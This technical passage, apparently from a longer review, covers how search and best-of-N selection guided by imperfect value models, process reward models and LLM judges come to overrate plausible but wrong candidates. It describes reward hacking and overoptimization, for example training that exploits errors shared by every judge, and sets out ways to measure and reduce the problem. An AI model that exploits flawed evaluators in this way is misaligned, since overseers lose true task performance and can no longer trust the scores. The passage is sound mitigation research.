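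The proposed remedy, VGB, takes a random walk on the tree of partial answers, so it can erase steps as well as add them. From a partial answer y, it moves to the continuation ya with weight π(a|y)·V(ya), or back to the parent of y with weight V(y), where π is the language model's probability and V is the estimated value. (Half the time it stays put, for technical reasons.) If a step leads to partial answers with low estimated values, the walk tends to go back.

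This limits the effect of errors in V, as a short calculation shows. Multiplying all the weights at y by π(y), the probability of writing y, doesn't change the probabilities of the walk's moves. The move down from y to ya then has weight π(ya)·V(ya), and so does the move back up. In the long run, a walk with symmetric weights visits each node in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A complete answer y connects only to its parent, so the walk visits it in proportion to π(y)·V(y). If V is exact for complete answers, the walk therefore visits them in the right proportions, regardless of the errors for partial answers.

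Errors in the estimates affect how long the walk takes. The theorem assumes that each estimate for a partial answer is between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε times the true value. For answers of H steps, the walk then needs on the order of H²·(1 + ε)⁴ moves, and it may need about H restarts before it stops on a complete answer. This is practical when ε is 0.1 or 1. But if a PRM scores a step at 0.9 when its true success rate is 1%, 1 + ε is at least 90, and the factor (1 + ε)⁴ is about 66 million. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the plausible but wrong steps that PRMs tend to overrate.

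Exact scores for complete answers are also a strong requirement. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result that doesn't need them, under a condition on average errors. The sampler still gives most good answers a reasonable share of their proper probability, but it can't reproduce the exact frequencies. They also show that no efficient method can work with only a limit on the additive error of the values. Scoring a step at 0.05 when its true value is 0.001 is a small additive error, but it makes the step look fifty times as promising as it is.

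In experiments, VGB came closer to the correct distribution than step-by-step sampling on the letter task, and its advantage grew with length. On strings of matching brackets, no standard method beat it on both accuracy and variety. When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for Python code, VGB's error in the distribution of their lengths was 70, compared with 92 for step-by-step sampling, a difference of about two standard errors. These gains mostly required extra computation, and the tasks were much shorter and simpler than the mathematical solutions on which PRM-guided search has performed poorly.

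## Telling the errors apart and choosing a remedy

A search can choose badly because of random noise, scattered error or bias, and its scores don't show which. The remedies differ, and running more rollouts, the usual remedy for noise, can make a biased search worse. A developer who has a trusted way to find true values, such as playing games to the end or checking finished answers, can measure the three errors separately.

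1. Score the same leaf several times. The spread of those scores is the random noise.
2. Score many leaves under one action and find the true value of each. The errors vary from leaf to leaf, and what remains of that variation after subtracting the noise is the scattered error. The spread of the raw scores won't do, because the leaves also differ in true value.
3. Average the errors from step 2. Their mean is the bias.
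4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the leaves that the search selects at its normal budget.
5. Run the whole search at several budgets, and plot its true performance next to the model's own score.

Only relative bias can change a choice, so steps 2 to 4 need doing for each of the leading actions.

### A worked example

Suppose a language-model judge scores partial answers to maths problems. The true value of a partial answer is the chance that the language model will complete it correctly. A developer picks 400 partial answers at random, has the judge score each one five times, and has the language model complete each one 100 times.

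Repeated scores of the same leaf have an average variance of 0.04, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.20. The developer then subtracts each leaf's share of correct completions from its mean score. The 400 differences have a mean of 0.05, which is the bias, and a variance of 0.0327. Noise in the mean of five scores accounts for 0.0080 of that variance, and chance variation in the 100 completions per leaf accounts for about 0.0022. The remaining 0.0225 is scattered error, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

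The correction for chance in the completions is easy to forget. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that noise in the trusted values looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. They propose measuring each true value twice, independently, and taking the covariance of the two resulting errors, which excludes the noise. The two measurements must have unrelated errors, so a second reward model is a doubtful choice. Afrin and Shihab found that two held-out judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on grade-school maths and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

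Most of the compute goes to the 40,000 completions. If the developer only wants to estimate the bias, about 3,400 leaves with one score and one completion each give the same precision, because averaging over leaves also averages out the random variation in single completions.

Next, the search generates ten candidate steps, whose true values average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and selects the one with the highest score. If all the errors are normally distributed, the selected step has the following values on average.

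| | One score per candidate | Mean of five scores |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's original score | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Winner's score when judged afresh | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Winner's true value | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Overestimate due to noise | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Overestimate due to scattered error | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Overestimate due to bias | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The drop from the original score to the fresh one comes from noise that selection favoured. The rest of the overestimate, 0.17 in the first column, is fixed error. Random leaves showed a bias of 0.05, so the remaining 0.12 is scattered error that selection favoured. With five scores per candidate, the part due to noise shrinks, but the part due to scattered error grows because scattered errors have more influence on which candidate wins.

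Shah and Li (2026) prove in *Holdout Best-of-N* that, without assumptions about the shape of the noise, the scores used to choose the winner can't also provide an unbiased estimate of the judge's average score for it. Scoring the winner once more does provide one, although the new score still contains the judge's bias.

If the gap between fresh scores and true values is much larger than 0.17, the search is probably reaching kinds of leaves that the random sample missed, which is the reason for step 4.

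### Reading the budget curves

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) plots both curves for a simulated robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. At each decision, the program sampled up to 75 short movement sequences from the model, predicted their results with a physics simulator and carried out the one with the best predicted result. The researchers deliberately added errors to this simulator, then scored the chosen sequence again with an accurate simulator.

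In one task, the robot had to put down a frying pan, and the predicted positions of objects had random errors of about 10 cm. When the number of candidate sequences rose from 5 to 75, the predicted score of the chosen sequence rose from 0.119 to 0.196, but its true score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task. It completed the task 100% of the time when the accurate simulator scored the candidates, so the candidates were good enough and the failures came from inaccurate scores.

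The gap between the curves widened here even though the simulator's error was random, so a widening gap doesn't prove bias. Very noisy scores would produce a flat true score. A clear fall in the true score suggests that the error depends on the candidate, or that the noise is heavy-tailed or unequal across candidates, unless the search also gets worse with accurate scores.

An average over many tasks can hide a drop in performance on some of them. Across all 60 tasks, the robot's safe completion rate rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% for the accurate simulator. But on one group of tasks involving people, with a simulated arm that responded too strongly, the rate fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. This drop is only about 1.4 standard errors, so 50 runs per point were too few to confirm it, and Khattar and colleagues picked out this group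 because it showed the effect.

### Reducing the noise

If noise is the largest part of the error, more rollouts are the simplest remedy, although adding only a few can make the better candidate less likely to win. In an example from Shah and Li, two candidates are worth 0 and 0.5, and each score is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The better candidate wins 75% of the time with one score each, but only 69% of the time with two. The drop occurs because such noise can cancel for one candidate and not the other, and the problem disappears with many rollouts.

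Variance-reduction methods try to get more from each rollout. Doubly robust MCTS, by Liu and Beam, corrects a predicted value V̂ at each step t of a rollout:

V̂(h₀) + Σ γ^t · w_t · ( r_t + γ·V̂(h_(t+1)) − Q̂(h_t, a_t) )

Here h_t is the history so far, r_t is the reward, Q̂ is the predicted value of the action, and γ is the discount. The weight w_t is the probability of the path so far under the policy of interest, divided by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. The term in brackets is the difference between what happened and what the program predicted. If the predictions are good, these differences are small and vary less than complete results do. The program backs up a weighted average of this estimate and the ordinary one.

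In noughts and crosses, the method won 63% of its games against standard MCTS at 20 rollouts per move and 88% at 100. In a simulated household, with GPT-4o-mini guiding the search, the method completed 50.4% of simple tasks, compared with 32.4% for standard MCTS.

Lower variance probably explains at most part of the new estimate's advantage. An advantage that came only from less noise would normally shrink as the number of rollouts increased, but this one grew. The policy of interest favours high-valued actions, so the new estimate is closer to the best child's value than a plain mean is, which could help with any number of rollouts. The published proof that variance falls also contains a sign error, since it requires the sum of two positive terms to be negative.

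Tuning the method's balance between the two estimates takes a lot of compute when every simulation calls a language model. The weights also multiply along a path, so if the policy of interest is twice as likely to take each of ten actions as the policy that generated the rollouts, the weight reaches 1,024 and one rollout can dominate the estimate. If a reward model supplies r_t, the method doesn't remove that model's bias.

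### Combining several reward models

Some fixed errors belong to one trained network and not to others. Scoring with several networks, called an ensemble, can reduce those errors.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiment with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. As before, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In some runs, they also flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

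True reward did not decline under any of the three rules when the labels were clean, even with 12,500 answers to choose from, but with flipped labels it eventually declined under the mean. Compared with a single model, the ensembles improved the final result by about 30% with clean labels and by up to 75% with flipped ones. A fifth member added little to the first four. The experiment could not detect every shared fault, because it didn't count errors that the five models shared with the large one.

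*Helping or Herding?* reported less encouraging results with human preference data. On a summarisation task, answers chosen by a single reward model beat unselected ones 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble whose members shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately raised it to 90%. The mean usually did about as well as the more cautious rules, and the minimum generally did worse. In Chang and colleagues' tests of a robot planner, by contrast, the minimum of ten value functions protected much better than their mean. A cautious rule probably helps when individual members are sometimes badly wrong, as with flipped labels or unfamiliar robot states.

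No rule for combining the members' scores helps with a mistake that every member makes. *Helping or Herding?* also trained language models against the ensembles and found five such mistakes. For example, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, from about 8% in the human-rated data, and summaries doubled in length. Training optimises harder than choosing among a few dozen answers, but a larger search would also favour these mistakes.

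More recent work measures how much judges' errors overlap. The formula for correlated leaves also applies to judges, so n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five open-weight models, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to only 1.4. These three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors tended to coincide.

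*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models share more of their errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues saw almost no difference between judges from the same company (0.40) and from different ones (0.42), so choosing judges from several companies may not help much. Their most independent panel mixed strong and weak judges and was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone, so adding judges to increase independence helps only if they are also accurate enough.

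The judges' scores can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If five judges all score an answer 0.8, its true value may be 0.8, or it may be 0.5 with all five overrating it by 0.3. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases. Step 3 of the procedure, the comparison with trusted values, is the only way to find out. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small trusted set of examples to identify shared mistakes.

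Five models also take five times as much computation to run as one, and pretraining them separately takes far more. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) considers this impractical for most organisations and tries to make a single reward model more cautious instead. Another option that needs less computation is an ensemble made from one shared network with several output layers. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three such outputs worked about as well as three separate models when used to train a language model. But because the outputs share nearly all of the network, they probably share most of its systematic errors.

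### Penalising uncertainty

A search can also keep track of how uncertain each score is. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, do this for epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from limited training data. A separate estimator gives each predicted reward and leaf value a variance, which is large for positions unlike those in training. For a simulation that collects rewards r₀, r₁ and so on, then stops at a leaf after T steps, the variance of the total is

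Σ γ^(2j) · Var(r_j) + γ^(2T) · Var(leaf value)

if the errors are independent. The discounts appear squared because doubling a quantity quadruples its variance.

The program must then combine the simulations that passed through an action. With independent errors, the uncertainty of the average would shrink with the square root of their number. But every simulation uses the same network, so Oren and colleagues instead average the standard deviations:

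σ(s, a) = (1/N) · Σ √Var_i

This estimate is correct if all the errors rise and fall together, and too high otherwise. If a hundred leaves each have an uncertainty of 0.2, the action's estimated uncertainty is also 0.2, not 0.02. Calling the same network many times therefore doesn't by itself lower the estimate.

When choosing actions, Epistemic MCTS adds βσ to each action's average value Q, where σ is the uncertainty in Q. Suppose action A has an average of 0.55 with uncertainty 0.05, and action B has an average of 0.60 with uncertainty 0.20. With β = 1, the totals are 0.60 and 0.80, so the search selects B. With β = −1, they are 0.50 and 0.40, so it selects A.

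Oren and colleagues use a positive β to explore during training, when trying an unfamiliar action produces real data that can correct the network. Their method solved a maze-like task with a single distant reward, while ordinary AlphaZero practically never solved the task. A planner that has to act on its choice should subtract the uncertainty instead. They propose this version but don't test it.

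Aghakasiri (2022), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in the Presence of Model Uncertainty*, used faulty simulators of three simplified Atari games to test a search that steers away from unreliable predictions. It sometimes did as well as a search with a perfect simulator, and it improved on plain MCTS even with a poor measure of the simulator's error. These errors were in predicting how the game would unfold, not in a value network, but the penalty that Hallak and colleagues subtracted in their Atari search shows that caution can also help when the value network is wrong.

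A penalty requires an extra estimator and some tuning. If it is too large, the search sticks to familiar actions even when an unfamiliar one is better. The penalty also misses errors where the estimated uncertainty is low. Epistemic MCTS assumes that the learned rewards are right on average, so a systematic overestimate with low estimated uncertainty gets no penalty. Ensembles can also miss errors far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

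### Checking the finalists

A trusted evaluator is often too slow to run on every leaf but can still check a few final candidates. In Cinquin and colleagues' experiments, the process reward model failed to select an available correct answer in about 7% of cases, and an exact check of all eight answers would have recovered it.

Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out when a check is worth its price. Let g be the cost of generating and scoring one candidate, k the cost of one check, and h(r) the chance that a candidate with score r passes. The cheapest way to find a correct answer is to check every candidate whose chance is above a threshold τ, which satisfies

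k · E[ max(h(r) − τ, 0) ] = τ · g

The expected total cost is then k/τ.

For example, suppose g = 1 and k = 10. A tenth of the candidates score highly and pass half the time, and the rest pass 2% of the time. The equation gives τ = 0.25, so the program should check only the high scorers. It would then use an expected 40 units per correct answer, compared with about 162 if it checked every candidate.

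In practice the program doesn't know h. Dughmi and colleagues propose a method that works in rounds with growing budgets and checks the highest-scoring candidates first. They prove that its expected cost is at most 154 times the optimum. This guarantee is very loose, but the method did well in tests on problems with at least one correct candidate. The cheapest fixed numbers of candidates and checks that also solved every one of these problems cost 2.9 times as much on competition maths and 5.5 times as much on programming.

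The proof requires that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, and this condition fails when search finds overrated candidates. If the high scorers in the example passed only 2% of the time, checking only them would take 1,000 units per correct answer. Final checks also can't recover a good answer that the search discarded earlier, which happened in most of the failed beam searches that Yu and colleagues examined.

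The check must also use information the evaluator lacks. Khattar and colleagues tried a filter that kept only movements the faulty simulator predicted would be safe. On the same saved decisions, the number of unsafe choices that passed the filter rose from 95 to 161 when the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75.

### Retraining and stopping early

If step 4 finds a large bias on selected leaves, the developer can label those leaves with trusted values and train the evaluator on them. The developer then has to run a new search with the retrained evaluator and test it on the leaves that search selects, because a good result on the old leaves shows only that the evaluator has learned those cases. KataGo, for example, was still vulnerable to new versions of the same attack after retraining.

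Even a small adjustment can help one task and harm another. Khattar and colleagues refitted only the two weights that their score gave to safety and progress, using states from searches with 75 candidates. On the tasks involving people, safe completion rose from 80% to 86% between 30 and 75 candidates. Before refitting, it had fallen over that range. Across 57 held-out tasks with the same simulator error, it rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%. For an arm that responded too weakly, refitting made both safety and completion worse. Retraining a whole network can correct more than refitting two weights can, but it needs many more trusted labels and has to be repeated as the search finds new errors.

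Stopping early takes fewer resources. The developer finds the budget at which true performance peaks, then keeps using it. This requires trusted results at several budgets, but only once, and it saves computation afterwards. However, the evaluator's errors remain, and the best budget differs between tasks. In the robot experiments, one task had more safety violations with 50 candidates than with 5, while the average over all tasks was still better with 75 than with one. Because the measured peak also depends partly on chance, the developer should confirm it on new tasks.

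A related option keeps all the candidates but picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the highest. With 75 candidates, this raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% for the overresponsive arm and from 48.7% to 53.0% for the underresponsive one. With random position errors, the gain was only 1.3 points. The best setting differed between the three kinds of error, and the gains may be slightly inflated because Khattar and colleagues chose the settings after seeing the results.

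### Where to spend the next unit of computation

These measurements can guide the choice between another rollout, another candidate, another level of depth and a better evaluator. The best choice is the one with the largest estimated gain in true performance per unit of budget.

For estimating the value of one action, Shah and Li give a convenient approximation. With a budget B, a cost c per evaluation, a variance V and a bias b, the mean squared error is about

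b² + c·V/B

In the worked example, one judge score of a random leaf costs 1 unit, with a variance of 0.085 and a bias of 0.05. If completing the answer and checking it costs 20 units, with a variance of 0.24 and no bias, the judge is more accurate for budgets below about 1,900 units, and checked completions are more accurate above that.

For choosing among n candidates with m scores each, the winner's true value exceeds the average candidate's by

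c(n) · t² / √(t² + u² + s²/m)

where c(n) is again the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The standard deviations of true value, scattered error and noise are t, u and s, or 0.15, 0.15 and 0.20 in the example. The table starts from five scores per candidate and shows the gain from doubling the total cost in four ways. It assumes that extra depth would reduce the scattered error from 0.15 to 0.12 and that a better evaluator would halve it.

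| How to spend twice as much | Gain starting from 10 candidates | Gain starting from 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Ten scores per candidate | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| Twice as many candidates | 0.032 | 0.019 |
| Deeper search | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| Better evaluator | 0.032 | 0.067 |

With ten candidates, doubling their number helps as much as switching to the better evaluator. With a thousand, switching helps more than three times as much as doubling, because c(n) now grows slowly while the evaluator's error still varies just as much from candidate to candidate. Scoring each candidate more times helps least in both cases, since five scores per candidate have already removed most of the noise.

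The assumed effect of depth is the least certain entry. A developer can test it by repeating the measurements on leaves one level deeper and then running the deeper search. The search itself has to be run because lookahead pathology can make decisions worse even when the leaf scores improve. The formula also assumes that errors are normally distributed and of equal size for all candidates. If the plot from step 5 shows true performance falling as candidates are added, another candidate has negative value even if the formula gives a positive one, and the money is better spent on trusted checks or a better evaluator.
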